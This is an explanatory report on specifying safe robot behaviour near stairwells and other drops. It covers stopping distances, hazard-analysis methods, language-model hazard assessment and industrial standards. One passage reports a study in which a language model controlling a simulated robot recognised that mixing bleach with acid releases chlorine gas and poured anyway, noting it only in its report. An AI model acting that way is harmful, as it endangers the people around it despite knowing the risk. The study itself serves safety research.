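# Specifying safe behaviour for robots in unknown environments, with unprotected drops as the test case

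## What it means to specify safe behaviour, and why a drop is a hard case

An autonomous mobile robot chooses its own path as it moves. Such robots carry parcels through offices, explore tunnels and work on building sites. Before engineers can show that a robot is safe, they have to define safety for it by writing down which events it must avoid, where it must avoid them, and what it must do when one is about to happen. This is harder when the robot works in places that nobody has prepared for it, because its designers have never seen the hazards it will meet there.

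An unprotected drop is a place where the ground falls away, such as a stairwell or the edge of a loading dock, with no rail or barrier to stop a robot going over. Roboticists call any hazard below floor level (a hole, a ditch, a ledge, descending stairs) a negative obstacle, as opposed to a wall or a chair, which stands up from the floor. The danger is real, and an office robot at Gumi City Council in South Korea fell down a staircase. Describing this danger is much easier than writing instructions that make a robot avoid it.

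### From hazard to behaviour

Most of the vocabulary comes from the safety of factory machines. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general design standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. ISO's examples of hazards mostly come from the machine itself, such as moving parts, electric arcs, noise and high temperature. A stairwell is part of the building, so for a mobile robot, a hazard has to mean any condition in the robot or its surroundings that can lead to harm.

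The definition of harm also has to be widened to include damage to the robot. ISO excludes property damage from the standard, so a robot that falls down an empty stairwell has harmed nobody, and the fall is a hazard only because someone could have been on the stairs. The robot's owner will care about the damage as well. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the exclusion but adds a note that the same procedure can work equally well for risks to property. Counting damage to the robot as harm is reasonable here, since whatever keeps the robot off the stairs also protects anyone below.

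A safety requirement states what the robot must or must not do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. Engineers derive high-level requirements from an understanding of how hazards arise, then refine them into detailed ones, according to the University of York's guidance on robotic systems, *1.3 Defining safety requirements*. Each requirement holds only for an operating context, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which somebody claims that the robot is safe. The hazards change with the context, even when the robot stays the same. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a factory or help in a retirement home.

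A safe behaviour is an action that engineers program in advance for a hazardous situation, such as stopping, slowing or backing away. First, an analyst identifies a hazard, such as a stairwell. An engineer then writes a requirement about it, a programmer turns the requirement into a behaviour, and the robot's sensors trigger that behaviour at the right moment. McDermid and colleagues describe a robot's operation as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They illustrate the step from sensing to understanding with a barometer. It measures air pressure, and software can work out altitude from that measurement after correcting for temperature and weather. Similarly, the software of a robot near a staircase must turn the distances its sensor returns into a claim such as "there is floor ahead", a step called sensor interpretation.

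A failure at any stage, from design to braking, is enough to cause a fall. A robot with good brakes can still drive into a stairwell if its software classifies the opening as floor, and good sensors do not help if the designers never considered stairs.

### What "the robot shall not fall" leaves open

One example is an indoor delivery robot that carries small packages between rooms. Its range sensor, which measures the distance to the surfaces its beams hit, sits 0.5 m above the floor at the robot's front edge. The robot travels at 1 m/s, a little below walking pace. Its software takes 0.3 s to react, and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s².

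During the reaction time the robot covers 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 m. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes another *v*²/(2*a*) = 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 m. The stopping distance, from when a hazard becomes detectable to when the robot stops, is therefore 0.8 m. This robot is hypothetical, but it resembles the ones Osborne and Hawkins worked with in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, which their university was developing to deliver small packages around an office building.

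No programmer could implement the requirement "the robot shall not fall" as it stands, because it leaves out too many details. A person given the same instruction fills these in without noticing. McDermid and colleagues regard this as the basic difficulty with autonomous machines, because people give them goals that are only partly defined and a computer must now supply the details that a human used to.

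One missing detail is how deep a step has to be before it counts as a drop. The robot can roll over a door sill one centimetre high but cannot survive a flight of stairs, and the limit between them depends on its wheels, speed and balance. This limit can vary greatly between machines. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) deals with vehicles that can drive on ramps steeper than 45°, so the ground beyond an edge may be a slope they can use or a drop that would destroy them. The requirement also has to specify both how far the floor descends and over what horizontal distance, because a wheelchair ramp may descend half a metre and be harmless.

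The designer must also decide which part of the robot may pass the edge. The robot tips over when its centre of mass moves beyond the area its wheels enclose, which happens some way after its front has passed the edge. If the front wheels sit 0.15 m behind the front of the robot, the body can hang over the stairs by nearly that much with every wheel still on the floor. Forbidding all overhang gives up this space, and on a narrow landing the robot may then be unable to turn round.

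A robot standing still five centimetres from a stairwell has not fallen, but a passer-by could knock it in. ISO's 2025 draft lists shocks among the external disturbances that can make a machine malfunction, and children's behaviour among the things a designer should foresee, so the designer can hardly dismiss a shove as somebody else's fault. No robot can withstand every shove, so the requirement must specify how much force the robot must resist or how far from the edge it must stay.

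Finally, the edge may be a poor place to stop. A robot parked at the top of a staircase obstructs everyone who uses the stairs. Osborne and Hawkins hold that a safe state is one in which the machine presents the lowest risk of harm, and suggest moving to a place of least obstruction. For the delivery robot, that could mean backing away over the floor it has just crossed, which is sensible unless someone is now standing there. A robot that stops safely but cannot find another route is stranded until someone fetches it.

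A fuller version of the requirement, with illustrative figures, might read as follows. On level indoor floors, the robot shall keep every wheel at least 0.2 m from any place where the floor falls by more than 3 cm within 10 cm; it shall keep its wheels on the floor under a sideways push of up to 50 newtons; and on meeting such a place it shall withdraw at least 1 m, clear of the path of people on foot, and report its position. An engineer could test a robot against this requirement, but meeting it would not rule out falls, since someone could push the robot harder. How much remaining risk is tolerable is a separate judgement, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) concede in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that "sufficiently safe" can be extremely hard to define. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous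 machine than from a comparable one under human control, and new risks have to be weighed against the benefits. Their method takes an acceptable definition as given.

### Two ways to write the rule

Even the fuller requirement does not specify what a robot should do when its software cannot tell whether a drop lies ahead. Designers can fill this gap with either "stop when a drop is detected" or "move only onto confirmed floor". Confirmed floor is ground that the sensors have observed and the software has judged able to carry the robot.

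| Sensor interpretation | Stop when a drop is detected | Move only onto confirmed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor ahead | Drive on | Drive on |
| Drop ahead | Stop | Stop |
| Cannot tell | Drive on | Stop |

The rules agree when the software reaches a correct answer but differ when it reaches no answer, which is common with drops. A hole may not send a beam back as a wall does, and *Virtual Surfaces* explains that the ground close to a vehicle hides the drop or slope behind it. Missing data are therefore often the only early sign of a drop, but under the drop-detection rule the robot does not stop when data are missing.

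That rule fails when the robot doesn't detect a drop. Singhani (2019), in *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs*, gives the example of a laser scanner that measures in a single flat plane, which detects walls very accurately but misses a downward staircase. A robot that relied on such a scanner and stopped only for detected drops would drive down the stairs even though its software was working as written.

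*ArtPlanner* (2023), a paper on navigation for legged robots, reports a near miss with a similar origin. During a preliminary run at the finals of an underground robotics competition, a robot exploring on its own reached a subway platform with a sharp drop and a wall a few metres beyond it. The team had tuned the exploration planner to be optimistic, and it planned a route into the free space above the tracks. Software that fills gaps in a map would not have helped, because with the far wall in view it would have drawn flat ground or a gentle slope across the gap. A check that the robot could reach the ground generally kept the detailed path from crossing the edge, and a safety threshold kept the robot's final position back from it. The researchers conclude that the threshold most likely prevented a severe fall. This is their own judgement of one run, but the run does show that a robot can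 combine an optimistic planner with a cautious safety margin.

The confirmed-floor rule causes needless stops. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), four-legged Spot robots explored a subway platform right up to its edge without falling, and climbed a small set of stairs. When they first met stairs from above, they did not plan a way down, because their laser sensors covered only 16.5° above and below the horizontal, too little to show the steps. The confirmed-floor rule would also have left this usable route untried. Stopping did have some benefit, because these robots can walk down stairs safely only backwards, and the team would have had to program that separately.

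Engineers call the share of time in which a machine can do its job its availability, and the choice between the rules trades availability against safety. Suppose that the delivery robot's software fails to interpret 1,000 patches of floor in a year and that one of them is an open stairwell. The drop-detection rule then leads to one fall, and the confirmed-floor rule to 999 needless stops. More generally, if *q* is the share of unreadable patches that hide a drop, stopping pays when

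*q* × (cost of a fall) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of a needless stop).

If each stop takes one minute of a caretaker's time, 999 stops take about 17 hours, which is a small burden compared with a person being injured. At ten minutes each, they take about a month of work, and the building manager may ask for a robot that stops less often. ISO's 2025 draft ranks safety ahead of a machine's ability to perform its function, which favours the confirmed-floor rule, but the stops would still take up just as much of the caretaker's time. Moreover, nobody knows *q* in an unfamiliar building.

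Designers can make the requirement less restrictive by letting the robot slow down before it stops. With *d* metres of confirmed floor ahead, the delivery robot can travel at any speed *v* for which 0.3*v* + *v*²/2 is no more than *d*. For 0.4 m of confirmed floor, this gives about 0.64 m/s. The robot can then move forward slowly and look again from a shorter distance. *Virtual Surfaces* describes a similar approach, in which the software places a provisional surface where it has no data and revises it as the vehicle gets closer and sees more.

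Neither rule helps when the software is wrong with high confidence. If it reports "floor ahead" at the top of a stairwell, the robot drives on under both rules, because "confirmed" refers only to the software's judgement.

### Why an unknown place changes the task

When the designer knows the building, there are simpler remedies, such as fitting a gate across the stairwell or marking the stairwell on the robot's map. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run driverless trains with a good safety record, and McDermid and colleagues point to its signalling system and its controls on access to the track. Stairways were prohibited areas for Osborne and Hawkins's office robots from the first version of the design. Such a ban works only for stairs that are on the map, and only while the robot's estimate of its position is correct. It doesn't protect against an unmapped drop, such as a floor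 hatch left open that morning.

A designer who has never seen the building can neither remove its hazards nor list them, which undermines the first step, hazard identification. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, part of the same York guidance, says that defining safe behaviour requires first identifying all the hazards of the robot's operation, but that nobody can prove the list is complete. This is a small problem in a closed workplace with well-understood tasks, because checklists and structured brainstorming get close to a full list. In an open environment the list may miss many hazards, and the designer has no direct way to measure how many.

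Writing a longer list does little to solve the problem. Osborne and Hawkins warn that completely describing an open-world context "could be an intractable task". If analysts recorded the size, colour and texture of every object, most of the data would be irrelevant to safety. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with a coarse description and add detail where the safety analysis shows it is needed. This keeps the work manageable, but it relies on analysts noticing what the coarse description lacks. The York guidance on *defining operating environment* also requires the description to remain correct throughout the robot's working life, and a renovation that removes a railing is enough to make it wrong.

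Stairs are also easy to overlook because they have nothing to do with delivering packages. Encountering them is a non-mission interaction, a foreseeable encounter with something outside the robot's task, so an analyst who works through the task step by step may never consider it. Hazard-aware design tries to correct for this by starting from both the task and a survey of what in the surroundings could cause harm.

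Besides being cautious, the confirmed-floor rule covers kinds of drop that nobody thought to list. It lets the robot move only onto floor, so the software needs a description of floor rather than one of drops, which vary a good deal between stairwells, pits, hatches and platform edges. The rule can still fail, because a rotten board or a tarpaulin stretched over a hole looks like floor to a range sensor.

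Hawkins and colleagues also require a machine to remain sufficiently safe when it goes outside the context its designers defined. This can happen any day to a robot in unknown surroundings, so a specification has to cover it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a robot can meet such a specification. Case studies of hazard analysis show whether analysts find the stairwell. Standards, law and manuals establish what designers and owners have to do about it. Geometry gives the distance at which a sensor 0.5 m above the floor can first reveal a drop, to compare with the 0.8 m the robot needs. Mathematical proofs show what follows from certain assumptions about brakes, sensors and surroundings. In fault-injection experiments, researchers deliberately introduce errors to find out whether the programmed behaviours still prevent harm. Perception tests measure how often software mistakes a hole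 for floor, or the reverse. Field trials and accidents show what happens when all these parts have to work together in real conditions.

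## What case studies of hazard analysis found and missed

Safety engineers usually look for hazards by checking each part of a machine's description against a fixed list of prompts, called guidewords, rather than through free discussion. The technique was developed for chemical plants and aircraft, and researchers have since tried it on mobile robots. Their case studies suggest that it finds faults inside a robot fairly well, but that a team can use it correctly and still overlook a hazard such as a stairwell.

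### How a guideword analysis works

The best-known version is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, which comes from the chemical process industry. A team takes each flow into or out of a system, such as liquid in a pipe, and combines it with words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More" applied to pressure gives high pressure, and "reverse" applied to flow gives liquid running backwards. The team drops combinations that make no sense and, for each of the rest, asks what could cause the deviation, what harm would follow and what the designers should do about it.

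SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a variant that researchers at York developed for software, with guidewords drawn from a survey of software failures. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) lists six of these guidewords. The table uses illustrative examples to apply them to one function of the delivery robot, driving along a corridor to the next office.

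| Guideword | Failure it describes | Delivery robot in the corridor | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The function does not happen when it should | The robot does not set off | None; the parcel is late |
| Commission | It happens when it should not | The robot sets off while somebody is loading it | A bruised hand |
| Early | It happens too soon | The robot turns before it reaches the junction | A collision with the wall |
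| Late | It happens too late | The robot brakes late at a doorway | A collision with someone coming out |
| Coarse | A value is impossible | The software requests a speed of 100 m/s | None, if a range check rejects it |
| Subtle | A value is possible but wrong | The robot drives 0.3 m to the left of its planned line | It depends on what is there |

The last row shows a limit of the method. A robot that strays 0.3 m from its line scrapes a wall in one corridor and falls down a stairwell in another. The guideword helps the team identify the steering error, but they can record the fall only if they already have the stairwell in mind.

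Even for faults inside the robot, some guidewords fit better than others. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes a case study in which analysts applied five SHARD guidewords to every step of a breast-screening process. All five made sense for steps in which something moves or acts, but "early" and "late" did not describe distinct hazards for steps that were purely logical decisions. The analysts recorded which guidewords did not apply.

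### The robot waiter

Dogramadzi's team ran its first study at Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in six sessions between April and June 2011. The robot, which existed only as a design, was a waiter that would take a customer's order, fetch the drink from a bar and deliver it. The researchers broke this job into tasks and sub-tasks, worked out which sensing, planning and movement processes each task needed, and applied SHARD's guidewords to the result. They wanted to find extra hazards for a safety standard on service robots, and to see whether existing methods suited autonomous machines.

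The guidewords worked well on the robot itself. For the task of picking up a drink, the team used "omission" to identify a failure in which the arm doesn't move, so the customer gets no drink but nobody is hurt. In another failure they identified, the arm hits the table, damaging itself and knocking over other drinks. The team responded by requiring proximity sensors around the arm. Applying every guideword to every task takes a long time, so the researchers covered only part of the design. They judged the results similar to those for machines other than robots, and useful as a source of safety requirements.

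Dogramadzi and colleagues report that in discussions the team kept turning from the guidewords to what might be in the room, because nobody could tell how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot might meet. For example, a robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child. The guidewords did not help the team list possible objects and people, and the team raised only those outside objects that the robot's job already involved. The researchers also warn that a tidy set of guidewords looks complete, so a manufacturer may believe its hazard assessment is complete too.

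The analysis could not have identified drops as a hazard, because the team assumed that the environment would be "a single-storey flat surface with no stairs to be climbed". Under this assumption, whoever decides where the robot works becomes responsible for any stairs, and that person may never hear of the assumption. It also fits badly with the places the team had in mind, which included restaurants, bars and homes, since many homes have a staircase and many more have a step at the door.

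The study is weaker evidence about drops than it first appears. The team had ruled out staircases before the first session, so it never looked for one. The study does show how an analysis can leave out a drop without anyone making a mistake in the analysis itself.

Dogramadzi and colleagues found a similar gap in the published analyses of other robots. One was a walking aid that drives itself across a room to the person who calls it, and its published analysis included no hazards from other things that might be in the room. Another team applied HAZOP to a therapeutic robot for disabled children and examined how child and robot would interact, but did not consider anything outside the planned tasks. The other teams may have considered more than they published.

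### Mission and non-mission tasks

The Bristol team explained the gap by dividing a robot's tasks into mission and non-mission tasks. Mission tasks are those the robot needs for its intended job, such as taking an order or carrying a drink, and designers find them by analysing the job. Non-mission tasks are whatever else the robot has to do to stay in working order and avoid causing harm, such as keeping clear of an edge or waiting for a child to pass. Designers do not expect the robot to need any one of these often.

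The team used this distinction to separate automatic machines from autonomous ones. A driverless railway is automatic because people either keep everything unrelated to its mission off the track or stay on hand to deal with it. A robot waiter in a café is autonomous because it has neither kind of help. On this account, the more non-mission encounters a machine has to handle alone, the more autonomous it is and the more expensive it is to develop.

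The researchers also claim that non-mission tasks "may well comprise the great majority" of what an autonomous robot does. They base this on how many such encounters came up in their sessions, but they don't give a count. The claim is plausible if one counts encounters, since a delivery robot may have five or six mission tasks and hundreds of kinds of object to avoid. It is less obvious for behaviours, because one behaviour, such as moving only onto confirmed floor, can deal with many encounters.

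An analyst needs more than a description of the robot's job. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in dangerous workplaces, similarly recommends that the definition of a robot's mission include both its tasks and the types of hazard expected where it will work.

### Surveying the surroundings

In response, the Bristol team developed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which analysts carry out before the conventional analysis. The analysts begin by listing what is in the robot's surroundings under three headings. The examples below come from a student's list for a care home.

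| Class | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Staircase, polished tiles, full-height mirror, sunlight |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles | Lamp, edge of a hole, trapdoor, trolley |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

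The obstacle categories refer to shape as the robot's sensors perceive it. The edge of a staircase is a linear obstacle because it is a line. Volumetric obstacles are further divided into those that cannot move, those that can be pushed aside, and those that move without a purpose.

Analysts then fill in a worksheet row for each item, recording how the robot should normally interact with it, how that interaction could fail, what the consequence would be and which safety measures would help. In one trial they described the failures with phrases such as "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". These work like SHARD's guidewords but apply to encounters between the robot and something else.

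Dogramadzi and colleagues report three trials. At a workshop in September 2011, four people who had not developed the method applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They noted that the robot might fall while passing a doorstep and hit people, and suggested either a sensor directed at the floor or an environment without small steps. They had therefore identified a drop, though a small one, for a robot whose designers had assumed a flat floor. The two analyses are not a controlled comparison, since different people carried them out under different conditions, but the doorstep is the sort of hazard the new method is meant to identify.

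A second workshop group looked at a robot for searching collapsed buildings and listed an "edge to vertical drop" as a linear obstacle. The group recorded avoiding the edge as the normal interaction and driving over it as the failure, which could injure people below and damage the robot. It suggested mounting terrain sensors high on the robot and using several kinds of sensor together. Its more inventive proposals included hooks at the back to catch the surface, an explosive bolt to anchor the robot, and a long body with its mass in the centre so that it would not tip when its front passed an edge. The members had no training in hazard analysis before that session. They said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed.

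In the third and most extensive trial, a master's student analysed a robot that guides elderly people round a care home, and devoted a worksheet to the staircase. In normal operation the robot would treat the stairs as a wall. The failure considered was that it would not notice them and would try to drive on. The safety measures included a gate at the top of the stairs, a floor-facing sensor, a protective stop, and training for the robot's users. Some entries are weak, such as a compass sensor to recognise that the robot is falling, which can report the fall only once it has begun. The authors say that a domain expert might challenge some of the assumptions, and that the student compiled the list by brainstorming, without visiting a care home.

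The trials also exposed problems with the procedure. The workshop participants needed help from the method's developers, ignored one column of the worksheet, and in one session filled in the table so haphazardly that they could easily have skipped something. On the search-and-rescue project, nobody knew enough about rescue work to be confident about the hazards. The researchers had hoped to keep the robot's mission from biasing the survey, but found that analysts still needed a general idea of the mission to know which situations to consider.

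### The survey applied to the delivery robot

For the delivery robot, the item is the edge of an open stairwell, a linear obstacle. The normal interaction is to pass along the landing and stay clear of the edge. The workshop's three phrases give the following rows.

| Failure | What happens | Consequence | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to interact | The software misses the opening and the robot drives over the edge | The robot falls onto someone on the stairs | Move only onto confirmed floor |
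| Too little interaction | The robot detects the edge but brakes too late | The front wheels cross the edge and the robot tips over | Keep the stopping distance shorter than the confirmed floor ahead |
| Too much interaction | The robot stays at the top of the stairs, or backs away without checking behind it | Someone trips over it | Check for people, then withdraw |

Other items on the survey change these rows. Under "surfaces", an analyst might list a polished floor that cleaners leave wet. If the wet floor halves the robot's braking deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², braking from 1 m/s takes 1 m instead of 0.5 m, and the stopping distance grows from 0.8 m to 1.3 m. With 0.4 m of confirmed floor ahead, the robot can travel at about 0.64 m/s on a dry floor but only 0.5 m/s on a wet one. Under "humans", the analyst would list people who push past the robot on the landing, which is a reason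 for it to keep some distance from the edge even when standing still.

The resulting requirement might read as follows. The robot shall move only while the confirmed floor in its direction of travel is longer than its stopping distance on the surface under its wheels. If it cannot confirm that much floor, it shall slow down, and stop if slowing down is not enough. It shall keep every wheel at least 0.2 m from an edge. After stopping at an edge, it shall check that nobody is behind it and withdraw at least 1 m. The building's staff would receive a separate instruction to close any gate across the stairs.

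This requirement covers the wet floor and the person standing behind the robot, which a requirement based on the edge alone would not. The analyst identified both by considering the stairwell, but only because they had a reason to list it.

### A checklist made in advance

Another way to remind analysts of the surroundings is to give them a ready-made list. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, prepared one by thinking through how a personal robot would carry out tasks on a factory floor, in a restaurant and in a home. They used the size and abilities of a real robot, the Care-O-bot 3, to judge where it would fit and what it might run into, but they did not operate a robot in these places.

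Each entry pairs a feature with a remark. Grass, gravel and rugs may make the wheels slip. Glass walkways may be hard to identify. Floors of varying height may make the robot unstable. Children may grab it or climb on it without understanding the safety instructions, and a deaf person may not hear its voice. The researchers write that none of the systematic methods they had examined would have led an analyst to identify one such hazard, a person whose clothes are wet from the rain.

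They used the checklist together with SHARD to analyse a robot that picks up parts, inspects them and carries them three metres to one of two conveyors, either alone or with a person handing it the parts. From the resulting requirements they wrote 22 safety policies, the software rules that restrict the robot's motors. Seven of the 22 came from the checklist:

- fire detection
- maintenance mode
- a sudden drop
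- an unscheduled change in the robot's weight
- unintended movement
- the orientation of the robot's axes
- high moisture on the floor

For one robot whose task had nothing to do with stairs or edges, the checklist produced a policy of stopping every motor when the robot detects a sudden drop. The guidewords had not produced this policy.

The count of seven in 22 is a share of policies, and a policy can cover several hazards or only part of one. Requirements that called for a change to the robot's body, or to the way it does its task, could not become policies, so they are not counted. The same team wrote the checklist, carried out both parts of the analysis and recorded where each requirement came from. Another team with more time might have thought of a wet floor without a checklist. The figure shows that the checklist contributed something in this case, but it does not measure the share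 of hazards that guidewords miss in general. Woodman and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they say that the checklist cannot cover every possible hazard.

### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Dogramadzi and colleagues concede the same about hazard analysis as a whole. A robot's operating time and environment have no fixed limits, so nobody can formally guarantee that analysts have found every hazard. The University of York also accepts this in its guidance, and asks designers to justify sufficient confidence in their list of hazards by the way they compiled it.

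The Bristol team responds by aiming to cover every type of thing a robot might meet, because analysts cannot list every individual object. Every object has a shape, which the robot will perceive as a point, a line, a surface or a volume, so an analyst who searches under all four headings covers every kind of shape. Environmental features are harder to divide into a complete set of types, so the team added a category for "other features" to cover the rest. Analysts still have to identify the individual hazards from their own knowledge.

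Categories that cover every possible hazard may still do little to help analysts think of specific ones. For example, "stairs" and "everything other than stairs" leave nothing out, but the second category doesn't bring any particular hazard to mind. Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that their choice of categories is arbitrary, and propose to judge it by whether analysts find the guidewords useful or complain that they get in the way. This feedback would reveal confusing categories but not missed hazards, because analysts can't report hazards they haven't thought of.

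Drops are also difficult to classify, because the scheme sorts things by the shape the robot perceives, and a hole in the floor may appear to its sensors only as missing data. An analyst who takes the categories literally has nowhere to list missing ground. The student who analysed the care home still listed drops under three categories, and having several places to list a drop gives an analyst several chances to remember it. The list included staircases among the areas, the edges of staircases and holes among the linear obstacles, and manholes and trapdoors among the surface obstacles.

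Combinations are harder to cover because the worksheet lists one item at a time. The wet floor beside the stairwell, for example, matters because the two occur together. A survey of 60 items has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, too many for a team to discuss one by one. The researchers also expect the number of encounters to grow as robots take on more tasks in more places, until identifying them by hand becomes too expensive. They think designers can credibly claim to have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards only for relatively simple robots with few tasks and predictable surroundings.

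### How many hazards do these methods find?

The Bristol trials provide little evidence about what share of the hazards the method finds or whether a rival would have found more. A case study by a method's own authors can show that people can carry out the method and that it reveals particular hazards, such as the doorstep. But the authors choose the robot, know what sort of hazard the method is supposed to reveal, and decide which results count as useful. The Bristol authors had not yet completed a full analysis of any robot, and they listed one as future work to test their claim of comprehensive coverage.

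More recent studies often report a number with nothing to compare it to. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applied four guidewords to the functions of an automated vehicle depot and identified eight hazards, which could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) compares several methods by experts' judgement of whether each applies to technical and to human sources of hazard. Its authors state that they did not evaluate how far the methods cover these categories.

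One could estimate how many hazards remain unfound with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams analyse the same robot separately. The first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all hazards, there are about 15 / 0.5 = 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

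The estimate depends on the teams being independent and on every hazard being equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both teams start from a description that leaves out the stairwell, both will miss it. Their lists will then agree more closely than those of independent teams would, and the estimate of how many hazards remain unfound will be too low. A better test would hide known hazards in a real or simulated building, assign teams to methods at random and count what each team finds. The teams would have to survey the building themselves, because a list of its contents would spare them most of the work of finding the hazards.

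### Analysis by language models

Language models could greatly reduce the work of repeating a hazard analysis. Much of the research on this uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts ask, for each command a controller can give, when giving it or failing to give it would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that a language model carry out part of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. The paper notes that software developers rarely use such methods because they take a long time and need experienced safety engineers. It is a position paper, so it gives reasons to expect an improvement but does not measure one.

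A faster analysis can still start from the wrong description. According to *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on deriving safety requirements for robots, existing tools typically give the model a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and ask it for the associated risks. The robot waiter's analysts started from a similar list. *ARGOS* objects mainly that a robot which takes instructions in ordinary language has no fixed list of functions, but the objection applies equally to surroundings that nobody has described. It proposes reasoning from the attributes of things instead.

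*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the analysis tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and system descriptions tampered with to steer the analysis. A description that accidentally omits the stairs would mislead the analysis just as much.

Another option is to run the analysis on the robot, shortly before it acts. Dogramadzi and colleagues had already argued that a truly dependable robot would need to identify new features of its environment and develop ways to stay safe around them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a step in that direction. Before the robot carries out a command, a language model checks it for four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) at three levels (the task, the environment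 and the user), 12 combinations in all. At the environment level, the model receives the layout, the obstacles and the other people present, and must list any further hazards. This directly addresses the gap the Bristol team found, but only if the sensors have detected the stairwell so that it appears in the layout.

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested how well five language models judge a hazard once they have the data, using 60 scenarios and 1,800 queries in total. When a single sensor reading exceeded its safety limit, the models scored from 0.975 to 1. When several readings were raised at once but each stayed below its own limit, the models gave no precautionary warning. They scored from 0 to 0.208 on one question and from 0 to 0.592 on another. Iqbal calls both ranges near zero, which fits the first better than the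 second.

The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study still covers the same type of problem as the wet landing, where a damp floor, a moderate speed and a nearby edge may each be acceptable alone but unsafe together. Iqbal gave the models the sensor readings, so the study tests how well they assess hazards but not whether they would identify them unprompted.

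A robot's software may recognise a hazard without changing what the robot does. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models both in single exchanges and in control of a simulated robot, and examined the episodes in which they acted unsafely. In single exchanges, the models had mentioned the hazard before acting in 90% of unsafe episodes. In robot control the figure was 55%, and in another 32% the models' visible output never mentioned the hazard. Part of the difference arises because the researchers' classifier had access to less of the output in the robot episodes. In one episode, a model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and poured. A robot at a stairwell could likewise identify the drop correctly and drive on, so designers program a separate behaviour to stop the robot.

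## What standards, law and manuals ask for

Once a hazard analysis has identified a stairwell, standards, laws and manuals divide responsibility for keeping the robot out of it among the robot's manufacturer, the integrator (the firm that sets the robot up on site) and the people who run the building. These documents are good evidence of what each party is supposed to do, but not of whether anyone does it or whether doing it prevents falls.

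### Barriers, forbidden zones and detection

Engineers can meet a requirement about drops with a physical barrier, a forbidden zone on the robot's map, or sensors on the robot that detect the drop.

| Method | Who carries the main duty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barrier | Whoever runs the site | Somebody leaves a gap in it or takes it away |
| Forbidden zone | Whoever draws and updates the map | The map omits the drop, or the robot misjudges its own position |
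| Detection by the robot | The manufacturer | The sensors miss the drop, or the robot stops too late |

A forbidden zone is an area of the map that the robot's route planner must not enter. If the zone's border is 1 m from the top of a staircase and the robot's position estimate is wrong by 1.2 m, the robot can be at the top step while its software places it 0.2 m outside the zone. A barrier works even when the position estimate is wrong, but somebody has to build it and keep it in place.

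Barriers and zones both require someone to know about the drop before the robot arrives, so detection is the only safeguard left in a building that nobody has surveyed.

Standards bodies put most of the duty on the maker. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the main standard for robots that work outside factories, requires the manufacturer and the supplier to meet its safety requirements. Japan adds a standard, JIS Y 1001, for the organisation that uses the robot. According to slides on the Cabinet Office's website, JIS Y 1001 deals with the service provider's protective measures, while the ISO standard deals with the designer's. The reason for the Japanese standard, according to a paper by Nakabo (中坊, 2019), is that a robot can be safe as a machine and still be dangerous if its users manage it badly.

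### Manuals for industrial robots

Manuals for industrial robots leave much of this work to the people running the site. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Quick Start* (2023), for a robot that carries loads around factories and warehouses, warns that the robot may drive down staircases or into holes in the floor and cause serious injury. Users must tell their staff not to rely on the robot to detect stairs or holes in time to stop.

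The company therefore relies on the other two methods. Users must mark every descending staircase and hole as a forbidden zone, put physical barriers around those in the robot's operating area, and keep the maps up to date. A forbidden zone alone may be enough if the drop is not close to where the robot works. In *Residual risks*, Mobile Industrial Robots also requires users to identify all hazards specific to their site when they set up the robot. This makes the customer responsible for the hazard identification described in the York guidance, though the customer may never have done one before.

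Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* requires barriers at loading docks, the top of stairs and any other vertical drop deeper than the largest step the robot can manage. A barrier must surround the hazard and be easy for the robot's safety lasers to detect. Users must fix it to a solid wall or floor, and it should be strong enough to stop a fully loaded robot at top speed.

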